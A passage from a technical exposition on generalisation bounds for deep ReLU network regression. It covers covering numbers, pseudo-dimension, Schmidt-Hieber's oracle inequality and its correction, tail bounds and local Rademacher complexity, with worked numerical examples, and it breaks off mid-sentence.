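3. **Later layers.** A unit in a later layer multiplies each incoming change by a weight of at most 1 and adds the results, and the ReLU function never widens a gap. The later layers therefore enlarge the change by a factor of at most p_k ⋯ p_L. The network's output changes by at most ηV.
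4. **All layers.** There are L + 1 layers of parameters, so |f(x) - f*(x)| ≤ (L + 1)Vη at every input x.

Rounding each non-zero parameter to a grid value within τ/((L + 1)V) of it is enough to represent every network to within τ. For τ ≤ 1, a grid of 2(L + 1)V/τ values between -1 and 1 is more than fine enough.

It remains to count the rounded networks. The total number of parameters is at most V, so there are at most V^j ways to choose the positions of j non-zero ones. Each of these then takes one of 2(L + 1)V/τ values. A network with j non-zero parameters therefore has at most (2(L + 1)V²/τ)^j rounded versions. Summing over j from 0 to s gives at most (2(L + 1)V²/τ)^(s+1), and hence

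log N(τ) ≤ (s + 1) log(2(L + 1)V²/τ).

This is Schmidt-Hieber's Lemma 5. One factor V covers the magnification through the layers, and the other covers the choice of positions.

For example, a network with ten inputs and five hidden layers of 100 units each has W = 41,601 parameters and V = 11 × 101⁵ × 2, or about 2.3 × 10¹¹. For a radius of τ = 0.0001, the logarithm in the lemma is 64, of which V² contributes 52 and the radius 9. Log N is then at most 2.7 million if all parameters can be non-zero, and at most 64,000 if no more than 1,000 can be.

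Width has little effect on the size of the sparse class. With s non-zero parameters, at most s units in any layer matter, so the lemma still holds if every hidden width above s is replaced by s. With 1,000 non-zero parameters, widening every hidden layer from 100 units to a million raises the logarithm from 64 to at most 87. Schmidt-Hieber's theory can therefore allow many more potential parameters than observations, provided few of them are non-zero.

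The cover can be longer than a list of the networks that a computer can store. For the network with 25 parameters from the earlier examples, the lemma bounds log N by about 523 at τ = 0.0001, while the log of the number of 32-bit versions is 555. For the network with 41,601 parameters, the bound is 2.7 million and the log of the count is about 920,000. For this network, the worst-case magnification is so large that the argument has to fix each weight to within 7 × 10⁻¹⁷, far finer than 32-bit storage allows. The cover's advantage in this case is that it applies to real-valued weights.

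### Pseudo-dimension

Pseudo-dimension measures how freely the functions in a class can vary at finitely many inputs. It is the largest m for which the class shatters some m inputs x₁, …, xₘ. The class shatters these inputs if there are levels y₁, …, yₘ such that, for every subset of the inputs, some f in the class has f(xᵢ) > yᵢ at exactly the inputs in that subset. If there is no largest m, the pseudo-dimension is infinite.

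Straight lines f(x) = ax + b have pseudo-dimension 2. Given two distinct inputs and a level at each, a line can pass above or below each level in any combination. This fails for three inputs x₁ < x₂ < x₃ with levels y₁, y₂, y₃. If (x₂, y₂) lies on or below the chord from (x₁, y₁) to (x₃, y₃), a line that passes above y₁ and y₃ must also pass above y₂. If it lies above the chord, a line that passes below y₁ and y₃ must also pass below y₂.

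- If y₂ lies on or above the chord, no line can be above y₂ and not above the other two levels, because a line that is not above the chord at either end is not above it in the middle.
- If y₂ lies below the chord, no line can be above y₁ and y₃ but not above y₂.

Lines have two parameters and pseudo-dimension two, but a class's pseudo-dimension need not equal its number of parameters. The functions sin(ax) have one parameter, a, and infinite pseudo-dimension, because a suitable, possibly large, value of a can produce any pattern of signs at suitably chosen inputs.

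For networks, depth makes the difference. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest pseudo-dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters and ℓ layers lies between

c Wℓ log(W/ℓ) and C Wℓ log W

for constants c and C. Here ℓ includes the output layer, so ℓ = L + 1. The two bounds have the same order unless the depth is nearly as large as the number of parameters.

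They work mainly with the VC-dimension, the version of this measure for yes-or-no rules, in which every level is zero. *A general approximation lower bound in $L^p$ norm* (2022) recalls a standard way to extend upper bounds on the VC-dimension to the pseudo-dimension. The level y becomes an extra input that the output unit subtracts, so "above y" becomes "above zero". This adds one input and one weight to the network.

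The upper bound comes from counting patterns. Fix m inputs and let the weights vary. What each first-layer unit receives at each input is a linear function of the first-layer weights. The places where these functions are zero cut the space of weights into regions, and within a region every first-layer unit is either on or off at each input. Inside such a region, what the second-layer units receive is a polynomial of degree 2 in the weights of the first two layers, and these polynomials cut the region further. At layer i the degree is i. Let Wᵢ be the number of parameters in layers 1 to i, and kᵢ the number of units in layer i. A bound on how finely polynomials can divide a space shows that layer i multiplies the number of regions by at most

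2(2e m i kᵢ/Wᵢ)^(Wᵢ).

To shatter the m inputs, the network needs 2^m patterns, so 2^m can be at most the product of these factors. Solving for m gives

m ≤ ℓ + S log₂(4eR log₂(2eR)), where S = W₁ + … + W_ℓ and R = k₁ + 2k₂ + … + ℓk_ℓ.

Parameters near the input contribute most to the bound, because a parameter in the first layer counts in every Wᵢ and one in the output layer counts only once.

The network with W = 41,601 parameters has S = 148,101 and R = 1,506, and the pseudo-dimension is at most about 2.6 million. The shorthand WL log W, with L = 5, gives about 2.2 million. Both figures are more than fifty times the number of parameters.

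The lower bound shows that a network can shatter many more points than it has parameters. Bartlett and colleagues store the points' labels in the binary digits of the weights, using n weights with m digits each to shatter mn points. Each input consists of two indicators, one for the weight and one for the digit. The first layer selects the weight, and the later layers read its digits one block at a time and return the requested one, so reading more digits requires more depth. By their formula, with n = 320 and m = 10, 642 parameters in 53 layers are enough to shatter 3,200 points.

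The construction relies on finely tuned weights and on steep functions that separate neighbouring digits. It proves that some networks of a given size are this flexible, so no bound that depends only on W and ℓ can be better. It does not show that a network fitted to real data uses this flexibility.

### From pseudo-dimension to a cover

A standard lemma converts pseudo-dimension into a covering number. Suppose that all functions in the class take values between -M and M and that the class has pseudo-dimension P. Measure the distance between two functions by their largest gap at the n sample points X₁, …, Xₙ only. Then for n ≥ P,

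log N(τ) ≤ P log(2eMn/(τP)).

We divide the output range into 2M/τ bands of height τ and record which band a function falls in at each sample point. Functions with the same record are within τ of one another at every sample point. There are (2M/τ)^n possible records, but a class that produced too many of them would shatter more than P points. Because the class can shatter at most P points, the exponent n is replaced by P.

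For simple classes, the lemma gives a much smaller bound than counting every conceivable record. For example, with straight lines whose outputs are cut off at -1 and 1, a sample of 100 points and τ = 0.1, there are 20¹⁰⁰ conceivable records, whose logarithm is about 300. The lemma gives log N ≤ 2 log(2,718), or about 16.

The lemma improves on the simpler bound n log(2M/τ) only when n exceeds P, and for the example network the available bound on P is 2.6 million. With 10,000 observations, the simpler bound is therefore smaller.

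A later theorem of Mendelson and Vershynin, which Ou and Bölcskei use, removes n from the bound. It measures distance by the root mean square gap under any distribution of inputs. For functions with values between -1 and 1,

N(τ) ≤ (2/τ)^(K·fat(cτ)),

where K and c are constants. The fat-shattering dimension fat(cτ) is defined like the pseudo-dimension, except that a function marked "above" must clear the level by at least cτ, so it never exceeds P. Together with the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, this gives ReLU networks of width H with outputs capped at 1 a metric entropy of at most a constant times H²ℓ² log(Hℓ) log(1/τ). Apart from the logarithm of τ, this is again the number of parameters times depth times a logarithm.

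### What each measure requires of the weights

Unlike pseudo-dimension, sup-norm covering numbers depend on the scale of the functions. In the class f(x) = ax, raising the limit on the slope from 1 to 1,000 makes the cover about a thousand times larger, and removing the limit makes it infinite. The pseudo-dimension is 1 in every case. Similarly, ReLU networks of a fixed architecture have an infinite covering number when their weights are unbounded, but their pseudo-dimension is still finite.

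Capping the outputs does not solve this problem, because a ReLU network with two units and large weights can rise from 0 to 1 over as short an interval as desired, starting at any point t. Two such networks with different values of t differ by 1 at some input if both are steep enough. Since there are infinitely many values of t, no finite list can represent all of these networks to within, say, 0.4 at every input. At n fixed sample points, however, most of these networks are indistinguishable, so the lemma for pseudo-dimension measures distance only on the sample.

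The table compares the counts for the network with ten inputs and five hidden layers of 100 units.

| Count | Assumption on the weights | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cover by Lemma 5, τ = 0.0001 | between -1 and 1 | 2.7 million |
| Cover by Lemma 5, τ = 0.0001 | between -1 and 1, at most 1,000 non-zero | 64,000 |
| Pseudo-dimension, upper bound | none | 2.6 million |
| List of all stored versions | 32 bits each | 920,000 |

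The pseudo-dimension in the third row still needs a logarithmic factor before it bounds log N.

A theorem based on pseudo-dimension, such as that of Farrell and colleagues, can leave the weights unrestricted, which is closer to how people train networks. A theorem based on covers requires a proof that networks with bounded weights approximate the target well enough, which Schmidt-Hieber gives for weights of at most 1 in absolute value.

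When such an approximation result is available, the cover can give a sharper rate. Kohler and Langer's bound for very deep networks of fixed width has an extra factor of log⁶ n and allows arbitrarily large weights. Ou and Bölcskei use networks of fixed width, depth of order n^(1/6) and weights of at most 1. For functions of one input with slopes of at most 1, they bound the expected squared L2 error by a constant times n^(-2/3), which is the minimax rate with no logarithmic factor.

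### How tight the count is

Lemma 5 is an upper bound, and its worst-case magnification factor V looks wasteful. Ou and Bölcskei asked whether a better argument could shorten the cover. For fully connected networks of width at most H, with at most ℓ layers and weights of at most B in size, where B ≥ 1, they proved that log N(τ) is at most

30 H²ℓ log((H + 1)^ℓ B^ℓ/τ).

When H and ℓ are at least 60 and τ is below 1/2, log N(τ) is also at least a constant times the same expression. The number of parameters is of order H²ℓ, and the logarithm in the expression contributes a further factor of ℓ log H. The factor of depth in Lemma 5 is therefore a property of the class.

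The lower bound comes from a packing argument. Ou and Bölcskei show that these networks can reproduce every continuous piecewise linear function of one input with breakpoints on an even grid, up to a certain height. The number of breakpoints is of order H²ℓ, and the permitted height grows exponentially with depth. The number of distinguishable heights at each breakpoint also grows exponentially with depth, and its logarithm gives the extra factor ℓ.

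The constant in the lower bound is about one in 92 million, so the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of almost three billion, although Ou and Bölcskei say they did not try to optimise the constants. The result therefore shows how the count grows with width and depth, but not how large it is for a particular network. The result is also limited because the packing uses functions with very large outputs, while regression theorems usually cap the outputs.

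In at least one case, capping the outputs does not change the order of the metric entropy. One-input networks of a large enough fixed width can approximate every function with values between -1 and 1 and slope at most 1 to within a constant times 1/ℓ², and capping their outputs at 1 does not worsen the approximation. A class that approximates all these functions to within τ must have metric entropy of at least order 1/τ, so the capped networks have metric entropy of at least order ℓ². The upper bound for networks of fixed width is also of order ℓ².

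The same paper shows that for sparse networks with at most s non-zero weights, s replaces H²ℓ in the upper bound when s is smaller. A lower bound of nearly the same form holds once s is at least a constant times d²ℓ.

The paper also explains the comparison with stored networks, whose weights have a fixed number of binary digits. Above a threshold radius, the covering number behaves as if the weights were real numbers. Below it, the covering number stops growing, and its logarithm is of the order of the number of parameters times the number of bits. For weights below 4 in absolute value with 30 binary digits after the point, a width of 100 and six layers, the formula gives a threshold of about 30,000. Every radius of practical interest is far below this, so listing every stored network gives the shortest cover up to constants.

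### Classes smaller than their parameter count

These results are for the class of all networks with a given architecture. Further restrictions on the weights can make the class much smaller, even if the number of parameters stays the same.

Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, cover networks with far more parameters than observations. Their bound, which extends a lemma of Kohler from the same year, does not depend on the number of neurons at all. It limits four other quantities:

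- the weights on the inputs are at most A in size;
- the weights between hidden layers are at most B;
- the absolute values of the output weights add up to at most C;
- each neuron takes input from at most r neurons in the previous layer.

The activation function is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(-x)), which has derivatives of every order. The limits on the weights therefore bound all partial derivatives of the network of any chosen order k. The proof divides the input cube into cells so small that, within each cell, a Taylor polynomial of degree k - 1 approximates the network to within τ/2. Every network in the class is thus close to a piecewise polynomial on the same cells. These piecewise polynomials form a vector space, and the pseudo-dimension of a vector space of functions is at most its dimension, as with the lines ax + b. The conversion from pseudo-dimension to covers then gives

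log N(τ) ≤ log 3 + D log(12eβ/τ),

where β is the cap on the outputs. Apart from factors that depend on d, r, k, B and the number of layers, D grows like A^d (C/τ)^(d/k).

The input weights matter most because they determine how quickly the network can vary. For a function with smoothness p, Kohler and colleagues set A, the bound on these weights, to a constant times n^(1/(2p+d)) log n. Then A^d is n^(d/(2p+d)) up to logarithms, and dividing by n gives the minimax rate n^(-2p/(2p+d)). Letting k grow slowly with n limits the growth of (C/τ)^(d/k). The network can be very wide. Even with one input, p = 1 and a single hidden layer, their theorem on gradient descent requires more than n²⁶ neurons, and a bound based on counting parameters would be useless at that width.

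The remaining factors are too large for the bound to be informative at ordinary sample sizes. D contains the factor (r + k)^(3dL), where L is the number of hidden layers. With one input, four hidden layers and r = 8, this is at least 9¹², or about 280 billion. The proof also does not apply to ReLU networks, because it uses a Taylor approximation, which fails at the ReLU function's kink at zero.

Other bounds replace the number of parameters with the size of the weight matrices. Many of them use Rademacher complexity, which is the highest correlation that any function in the class has with random signs, on average. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) reviews this work. One well-known bound contains the product over all layers of the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared entries of a weight matrix. This bound does not depend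 explicitly on width, but the product can be very large. Suppose that every weight matrix in the example network has all its singular values equal to 1, so that no layer magnifies its input. The squared Frobenius norm is then the rank of the matrix. The ranks are 10 for the first matrix, 100 for each of the next four and 1 for the output, so their product is a billion, which is much larger than the parameter count.

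Ledent and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their starting point is evidence that training tends to produce weight matrices of approximately low rank, especially in deep networks. A matrix with m rows, d columns and rank r has only about (m + d)r free parameters instead of md. Real weight matrices are rarely of exactly low rank, so the proof splits each matrix at a threshold for its singular values:

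- The part with large singular values has low rank, and a parameter count covers it.
- The part with small singular values has a small Frobenius norm, and a norm-based argument covers it.

The threshold balances the two contributions. The resulting bound depends on the sum of the singular values, each raised to a power q between 0 and 2. As q approaches zero, this sum approaches the rank.

For matrices of exactly low rank, the number of observations needed grows like the depth times the sum over layers of (rows + columns) × rank. In the example network, this product is about 490,000 at full rank and 55,000 if no matrix has rank above 10, before constants and logarithms. The bound holds for all values of q at once, so an analyst can choose the best q after training. It applies to bounded Lipschitz losses and controls the gap between expected and training loss at order 1/√n rather than the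 faster 1/n.

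## Bounding the error with a cover of the network class

Replacing K with a covering number lets the union bound apply to the fitted network, even when the same data serve for both fitting and the guarantee. Schmidt-Hieber proves such a result for normal noise, but he integrates the tail bound early in his proof and so bounds the expected error. Keeping the tail bound to the end gives a high-probability bound with the same tools.

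### Schmidt-Hieber's oracle inequality

Suppose that f₀ and every function in the class take values between 0 and M, where M ≥ 1, and that the noise is standard normal. Let N be the covering number of the class at a radius τ of at most 1, with distance measured by the largest gap over all inputs, and let N ≥ 3. Let f̂ be any estimator that returns a function in the class, and let Δₙ be its expected optimisation error. Schmidt-Hieber's Lemma 4 states that, for every ε between 0 and 1,

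E‖f̂ - f₀‖² ≤ (1+ε)² [ inf ‖f - f₀‖² + M²(18 log N + 72)/(nε) + 32τM + Δₙ ],

where the infimum runs over all f in the class. Statisticians call this an oracle inequality, because it compares f̂ with the function that an oracle who knew f₀ would pick. The second term is the price of choosing from the class with n observations. The third is the price of replacing networks by representatives. A smaller ε brings the factor in front closer to 1 but raises the second term.

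Theorem 2 in the same paper applies the lemma to sparse networks with d inputs, L hidden layers and at most s non-zero parameters. With τ = 1/n and the bound on log N from Lemma 5, the second and third terms together are at most a constant times

M²(s+1) log(n(s+1)^L d)/n.

The theorem also covers functions that take negative values. *Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning* (2018), which reuses the lemma, makes the same extension by replacing M with 2M.

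This formula accounts for the factor log³ n in Schmidt-Hieber's rate. For a β-smooth f₀, the network needs about n^(d/(2β+d)) log n non-zero parameters, where the factor log n comes from approximating multiplication. The logarithm in the formula is of order L log n, which is log² n because L is of order log n. Schmidt-Hieber thinks the extra logarithms are probably an artefact of the proof.

### Comparing new inputs with training inputs

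Write r̂ = ‖f̂ - f₀‖² for the squared L2 error, and let

q̂ = (1/n) Σ (f̂(Xᵢ) - f₀(Xᵢ))²

be the same squared gap averaged over the training inputs. The training loss controls q̂, whereas the theorem concerns r̂, and q̂ may be too small because f̂ depends on the training inputs.

To compare r̂ and q̂, the proof introduces a second set of inputs X₁′, …, Xₙ′, drawn independently from the same distribution. This ghost sample exists only in the proof, so separating training data from fresh data uses up no observations. Since f̂ does not depend on the ghost inputs, r̂ is the expected value of (1/n) Σ (f̂(Xᵢ′) - f₀(Xᵢ′))² over them. The gap between r̂ and q̂ is thus the expected difference between the same average taken over the ghost inputs and over the training inputs.

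The proof next replaces f̂ with the nearest centre of the cover, which differs from f̂ by at most τ at every input. Schmidt-Hieber bounds the resulting change in the two averages by 9τM. The nearest centre still depends on the data, so the proof takes a maximum over all N centres. The 2018 paper on adaptivity reports flaws in an early version of the proof, including a uniform bound incorrectly applied to an estimator.

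For the centre f_j, let r_j be its squared L2 error, and let g_j(Xᵢ, Xᵢ′) be its squared gap to f₀ at the ghost input minus that at the training input. This difference has mean zero and variance at most 8M²r_j. A plain union bound would have to use the largest variance for every centre, and the result would be of order √(log N/n). Schmidt-Hieber instead divides each sum by a weight proportional to its standard deviation:

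T = max over j of |Σ g_j(Xᵢ, Xᵢ′)| / (M w_j), where w_j = max(√r_j, M√(log N/n)).

The second entry in the maximum keeps the weight from becoming tiny when a centre is very close to f₀. Bernstein's inequality has a term for the range of the variables as well as one for their variance, and dividing by a tiny weight would make the range term large.

Bernstein's inequality and the union bound over the N centres then give

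P(T ≥ t) ≤ 2N exp(-3t√(log N)/(16√n)) for t ≥ 6√(n log N).

At this point the proof gives up the probability statement. Schmidt-Hieber integrates the tail to obtain E[T] ≤ 6√(n log N) + (32/3)√(n/log N) and E[T²] ≤ 36n log N + 256n. He needs the second moment because the weight of the selected centre is about √r̂, which is random too, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality separates E[√r̂ · T] into √(E[r̂]) and √(E[T²]). The result is

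|E[r̂] - E[q̂]| ≤ 2c√(E[r̂]) + d,

with c² = M²(9 log N + 64)/n and d = M²(6 log N + 11)/n + 26τM.

The unknown E[r̂] appears on both sides, as r did in the held-out bound. Write a for E[r̂] and b for E[q̂]. The inequality 2c√a ≤ εa/(1+ε) + (1+ε)c²/ε lets us move a share of a to the left, which gives

a ≤ (1+ε)(b + d) + (1+ε)²c²/ε.

Only c² appears in the solution, so the comparison costs log N/n instead of its square root.

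Ou and Bölcskei obtain the same order without weights. For each centre, they subtract twice the sample average from the mean, and they bound the expected maximum of these differences over the cover. When log N is smaller than n, their bound is of smaller order than the standard bound for the maximum of N sub-Gaussian variables.

### The noise and the maximum of N Gaussians

It remains to bound q̂. For any fixed f in the class, the training loss of f̂ exceeds that of f by at most Δₙ on average. Substituting Y = f₀(X) + ξ into both losses and cancelling the squared noise gives

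E[q̂] ≤ ‖f - f₀‖² + E[(2/n) Σ ξᵢ f̂(Xᵢ)] + Δₙ.

The noise term would have mean zero if f̂ were fixed, but a trained network fits some of the noise. The term is therefore usually positive, and its size measures how much the network overfits.

Schmidt-Hieber again moves to the nearest centre. Given the inputs, the sum Σ ξᵢ(f_j(Xᵢ) - f₀(Xᵢ)) is normal for each centre, and dividing it by its standard deviation gives a standard normal variable. The data may select the worst of these N variables, but its square cannot exceed the largest of the N squares, whose mean is at most 3 log N + 1. This holds even though the N variables depend on one another. The noise term is therefore at most

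2√(E[q̂](3 log N + 1)/n) + 6τ.

This inequality has E[q̂] on both sides, and solving it as before bounds E[q̂]. Combining the two bounds gives Lemma 4. Of the coefficient 18 in front of log N, 12 comes from the comparison of inputs and 6 from the noise. Schmidt-Hieber notes that the proof extends easily to other noise distributions, since it uses normality only in this step.

### What the published correction changes

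Schmidt-Hieber and Vu (2023), in their *Correction to "Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function"*, replace a condition on depth in Theorem 1, the paper's main result on rates. That theorem combines the oracle inequality with an approximation result for a composition of functions, the i-th of which has smoothness βᵢ and depends on tᵢ variables. The original condition required a depth of at least

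log₂ n · Σ log₂(4 max(tᵢ, βᵢ)).

The corrected condition multiplies the i-th term of the sum by (βᵢ + tᵢ)/(2βᵢ* + tᵢ). The effective smoothness βᵢ* is βᵢ reduced by any later functions in the composition that have smoothness below 1. The corrected proof chooses a separate resolution for approximating each component function, whereas the original used the same resolution for all of them.

For a single function of four inputs with β = 2 and n = 10,000, the minimum depth falls from 54 to 40 layers. But the new condition is stricter when later functions are rough enough that βᵢ exceeds 2βᵢ*. For example, if an inner function of one variable has smoothness 2 and the outer function has smoothness 1/4, then the inner function has βᵢ* = 1/2, and its term in the condition grows by half.

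Neither Lemma 4 nor Theorem 2 contains this depth condition, so the oracle inequality still holds. The correction adds some factors of M that were missing from the weights w_j and the tail bound for T in the proof of Lemma 4. The formulas above include them, and Schmidt-Hieber and Vu confirm that the comparison of r̂ with q̂ remains valid.

### Keeping the tail

Lemma 4 bounds only a mean, but the steps of its proof give a bound with a log(1/δ) term instead of the 1/δ factor from Markov's inequality. We derive the following bound from those steps, using simple rather than sharp constants. It is not a theorem from Schmidt-Hieber's paper.

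Keep the assumptions of Lemma 4, place the centres between 0 and M, and let f̂ be the empirical risk minimiser. Fix any comparison function f in the class, and write r_f for its squared L2 error. Then for every γ > 0, with probability at least 1 - e^(-γ),

r̂ ≤ 12r_f + 41M²(log(4N) + γ)/n + 42Mτ.

Let λ = log(4N) + γ. If λ > n, the right-hand side exceeds M², the largest possible value of r̂, and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let q_j and q_f be the averages of the squared gap over the training inputs for the centre f_j and for f. Four statements hold together, apart from rare samples:

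1. **Centres.** The centres do not depend on the data, so Bernstein's inequality compares q_j with its mean r_j directly, without a ghost sample. The squared gap lies between 0 and M² and has variance at most M²r_j. Hence r_j ≤ 2q_j + (10/3)M²λ/n for all N centres, except with probability at most Ne^(-λ).
2. **Noise at the centres.** Given the inputs, Σ ξᵢ(f_j(Xᵢ) - f(Xᵢ)) is normal with mean zero. For all N centres it is at most √(2λ) standard deviations, except with probability at most Ne^(-λ).
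3. **Rounding.** The average of |ξᵢ| is at most 3, except with probability at most e^(-λ). Replacing f̂ by its nearest centre therefore changes the noise term by at most 6τ.
4. **Comparison function.** Since f is fixed, Bernstein's inequality gives q_f ≤ (3/2)r_f + (5/3)M²λ/n, except with probability at most e^(-λ).

The failure probabilities add up to (2N + 2)e^(-λ), which is at most e^(-γ). On every other sample, the training loss of f̂ is no larger than that of f, which means that

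q̂ ≤ q_f + (2/n) Σ ξᵢ(f̂(Xᵢ) - f(Xᵢ)).

By statements 2 and 3, the last term is at most 2(√q̂ + √q_f)√(2λ/n) + 9τ. Moving half of q̂ to the left gives q̂ ≤ 4q_f + 12λ/n + 18τ. Statement 1, with the nearest centre in place of f̂, gives r̂ ≤ 2q̂ + (10/3)M²λ/n + 6Mτ. Substituting the bound on q̂ and then applying statement 4 completes the derivation.

Balancing the terms more carefully can bring the factor 12 as close to 1 as we like, but it makes other constants larger. Integrating the tail as the last step adds only 41M²/n to the bound and gives an expectation bound of the same form as Lemma 4. The argument also works for non-normal noise with equally light tails, with constants that depend on the scale of the noise.

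Because γ is added to log N and does not multiply it, the failure probability δ has little effect on the middle term of the bound when log N is large. The network with 25 parameters from the earlier examples has weights between -1 and 1 and outputs capped to lie between 0 and 1. For this network, with n equal to one million and τ = 1/n, Lemma 5 gives log N ≤ 643. The middle term is 0.0265 for δ = 0.05 and 0.0270 for δ = 10⁻⁶, so a failure probability 50,000 times smaller raises it by about 2%. The term doubles only when γ reaches log(4N).

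High-probability bounds exist for related settings. *Chaining Bounds for Empirical Risk Minimization* (2016) proves them for empirical risk minimisers with random inputs, even when the noise and the estimates are unbounded. It uses chaining, which replaces a single cover with a sequence of increasingly fine covers. *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) bounds the error of a deep Huber estimator, which penalises large residuals linearly instead of quadratically. That bound depends on the metric entropy of the network class and holds for any δ between 0 and 1.

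### A uniform inequality for covers on the sample

Michael Kohler and his co-authors take another route. It starts from Theorem 11.4 in the 2002 book on nonparametric regression by Györfi, Kohler and colleagues. Suppose that the outcomes and all functions in the class lie between -M and M. As in the held-out bound, let D̄_f be the average excess loss of f over f₀, now computed on the training data. The inequality, in the form that Braun, Kohler and Krzyżak (2019) apply in *Analysis of the rate of convergence of neural network regression estimates*, states that the probability that some f in the class has

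‖f - f₀‖² > 2D̄_f + u

is at most

14 N₁(u/(80M)) exp(-nu/(5136M²)).

Here N₁ is the covering number when the distance between two functions is their average gap at n sample points, and the bound uses its largest value over all possible positions of those points. The inequality has the same form as the bound for a single network on held-out data, r ≤ 2D̄ + 43M²γ/m, but it holds for every function in the class at once, so it applies to f̂ however the analyst chose it.

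The standard argument needs a ghost sample because a cover at the sample points changes with the sample, so its centres are not fixed functions and Bernstein's inequality does not apply to them directly. The argument first replaces the expected loss by the average over the ghost sample. Swapping an observation with its ghost counterpart does not change the joint distribution, so the proof can decide each swap by a coin toss. Once we fix all 2n observations, only the coin tosses are random, so the cover is fixed and the union bound applies.

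The threshold u has to be large enough for the exponential to outweigh the covering number. For u ≥ 80/n, the covering number is at most N₁(1/(nM)), because a larger radius needs fewer centres. Braun and colleagues choose

u₀ = (5136M²/n) log(14 N₁(1/(nM))),

where the probability bound equals 1. Below u₀ it carries no information, and above u₀ it falls exponentially. Integrating the part above u₀ adds only 5136M²/n to the mean, so the estimation error is of order M² log N₁/n.

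Stopping before the integration gives a high-probability bound. For u = u₀ + 5136M²γ/n, the failure probability is at most e^(-γ). Combined with the bound on D̄_f for a fixed comparison function, this bounds the error of the empirical risk minimiser by a term of order (log N₁ + γ)/n plus a multiple of the approximation error. The constant 5136 is about 125 times the constant 41 above. With M = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, u is 3.7 even if a single function covers the whole class, while the squared L2 error cannot exceed 4.

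### What each route assumes

The two routes place their restrictions on different parts of the problem.

| | Schmidt-Hieber's lemma | Theorem 11.4 as Kohler's group uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between functions | Largest gap over all inputs | Average gap at the sample points |
| Network weights | Between -1 and 1 | No limit needed |
| Noise | Standard normal | Outcomes with E[exp(cY²)] finite for some c > 0 |
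| Network outputs | Capped by the definition of the class | Cut off at a level of order log n after fitting |
| Estimation error | M² log N/n | log² n · log N₁/n |

The second column needs no limit on the weights because a bound on the pseudo-dimension also bounds N₁. Kohler and Langer use this approach for fully connected networks. They bound the expected squared L2 error by a constant times log² n · (log N₁ + 1)/n plus twice the approximation error.

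The factor log² n comes from truncation. Theorem 11.4 requires bounded outcomes, so the proof truncates outcomes and estimates at βₙ = c log n, and βₙ² replaces M². Braun and colleagues show that, under the condition on Y in the table, truncation changes the expected error by at most order log² n/n. Kohler and colleagues use the same condition in their 2026 work on dependent data.

Truncation matters more when we require a very small failure probability. The probability that some outcome in the sample exceeds βₙ is at most of order n exp(-cβₙ²). With βₙ of order log n, this bound is smaller than any power of 1/n, but for large n it is still larger than exp(-n^a) for every a > 0. Reducing it to exp(-n^a) would require raising βₙ to order n^(a/2), which multiplies the estimation error by about n^a. The derivation from Schmidt-Hieber's steps avoids this loss because it uses the normal tail of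 the noise directly, without truncating the outcomes.

Both routes still need an estimator with a small training loss. Braun and colleagues obtain one by fixing most of the weights before seeing the data, so that the inner layers compute pieces of local Taylor polynomials. They fit only the output weights, by least squares with a small penalty. The minimiser then solves a system of linear equations, and the estimator reaches the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor. The drawback is that the network does not learn its inner layers from the data.

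## Localising the analysis around the target function

Networks close to f₀ have excess losses with small variance. Schmidt-Hieber's proof uses this fact by weighting each member of a fixed cover, while localisation applies it to the whole class at once. A localised proof first shows that the fitted network lies within some distance of f₀. It then analyses only the networks within that distance, and because their excess losses vary less, it obtains a smaller distance bound. Farrell and colleagues use this method to prove a high-probability bound for networks with unrestricted weights. In this section, r is an L2 distance between functions, so r² is a squared L2 error.

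### One bound for the whole class

Let f̂ be the empirical risk minimiser and f the best network in the class. Since f̂ has the smaller training loss,

R(f̂) - R(f) ≤ [R(f̂) - R(f)] - [Rₙ(f̂) - Rₙ(f)].

The right-hand side is the gap between the mean of a loss difference and its average over the training data. If two networks are far apart, their loss difference on one observation has a standard deviation of constant size, and its average over n observations typically differs from the mean by order 1/√n. A bound that covers every pair of networks in the class therefore cannot be smaller than order 1/√n, even if f̂ is very close to f₀.

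With n = 10,000, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/n is 0.0001. *Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) attributes the slower 1/√n rate to global measures of complexity, which count every function in the class even though the learning algorithm will probably pick one with small error.

### Rademacher complexity

Let η₁, …, ηₙ be random signs, each 1 or -1 with probability 1/2 and independent of the data. The Rademacher complexity of a class G of functions is

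Rad(G) = E[ sup (1/n) Σ ηᵢ g(Zᵢ) ],

where the supremum runs over all g in G, Zᵢ is the i-th observation, and the expectation is over both the data and the signs. The empirical version holds the data fixed and averages over the signs only.

Rad(G) is large if, for typical random signs, some function in the class matches them well. Such a class can also match noise. A single function has complexity zero. The class of all functions with values between -1 and 1 has complexity 1 when the inputs are all different, because for every pattern of signs it contains a function that reproduces that pattern.

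The expected largest gap between mean and sample average over G is at most 2 Rad(G). This symmetrisation inequality follows from the ghost-sample argument behind Theorem 11.4, with the signs ηᵢ as the coin tosses. The factor 2 comes from the two samples.

Koltchinskii (2006), in *Local Rademacher Complexities and Oracle Inequalities in Risk Minimization*, states a global bound of this kind for functions with values between 0 and 1. The largest gap exceeds twice the largest correlation between a function in the class and one draw of random signs, plus 3t/√n, with probability at most exp(-2t²/3). When this probability bound is δ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the 3t/√n term is 0.079, no matter how small the class is.

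The local complexity Rad(r) includes only the differences f - f₀ for networks with ‖f - f₀‖ ≤ r. One of Koltchinskii's examples shows how it depends on r. Suppose the class consists of linear combinations of D fixed functions, and f₀ is one of them. Then the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

Rad(r) ≤ r√(D/n).

With D = 100 and n = 10,000, the complexity is 0.1 at r = 1 and 0.01 at r = 0.1, shrinking in proportion to the radius r.

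### A uniform inequality with a variance term

Symmetrisation controls only an expected value. For a high-probability bound, the proof uses a consequence of Talagrand's inequality, which extends Bernstein's inequality from one function to a class. Suppose that every g in G takes values in an interval of length b and has variance at most V. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson prove that, for every α > 0, with probability at least 1 - e^(-γ), all g in G satisfy

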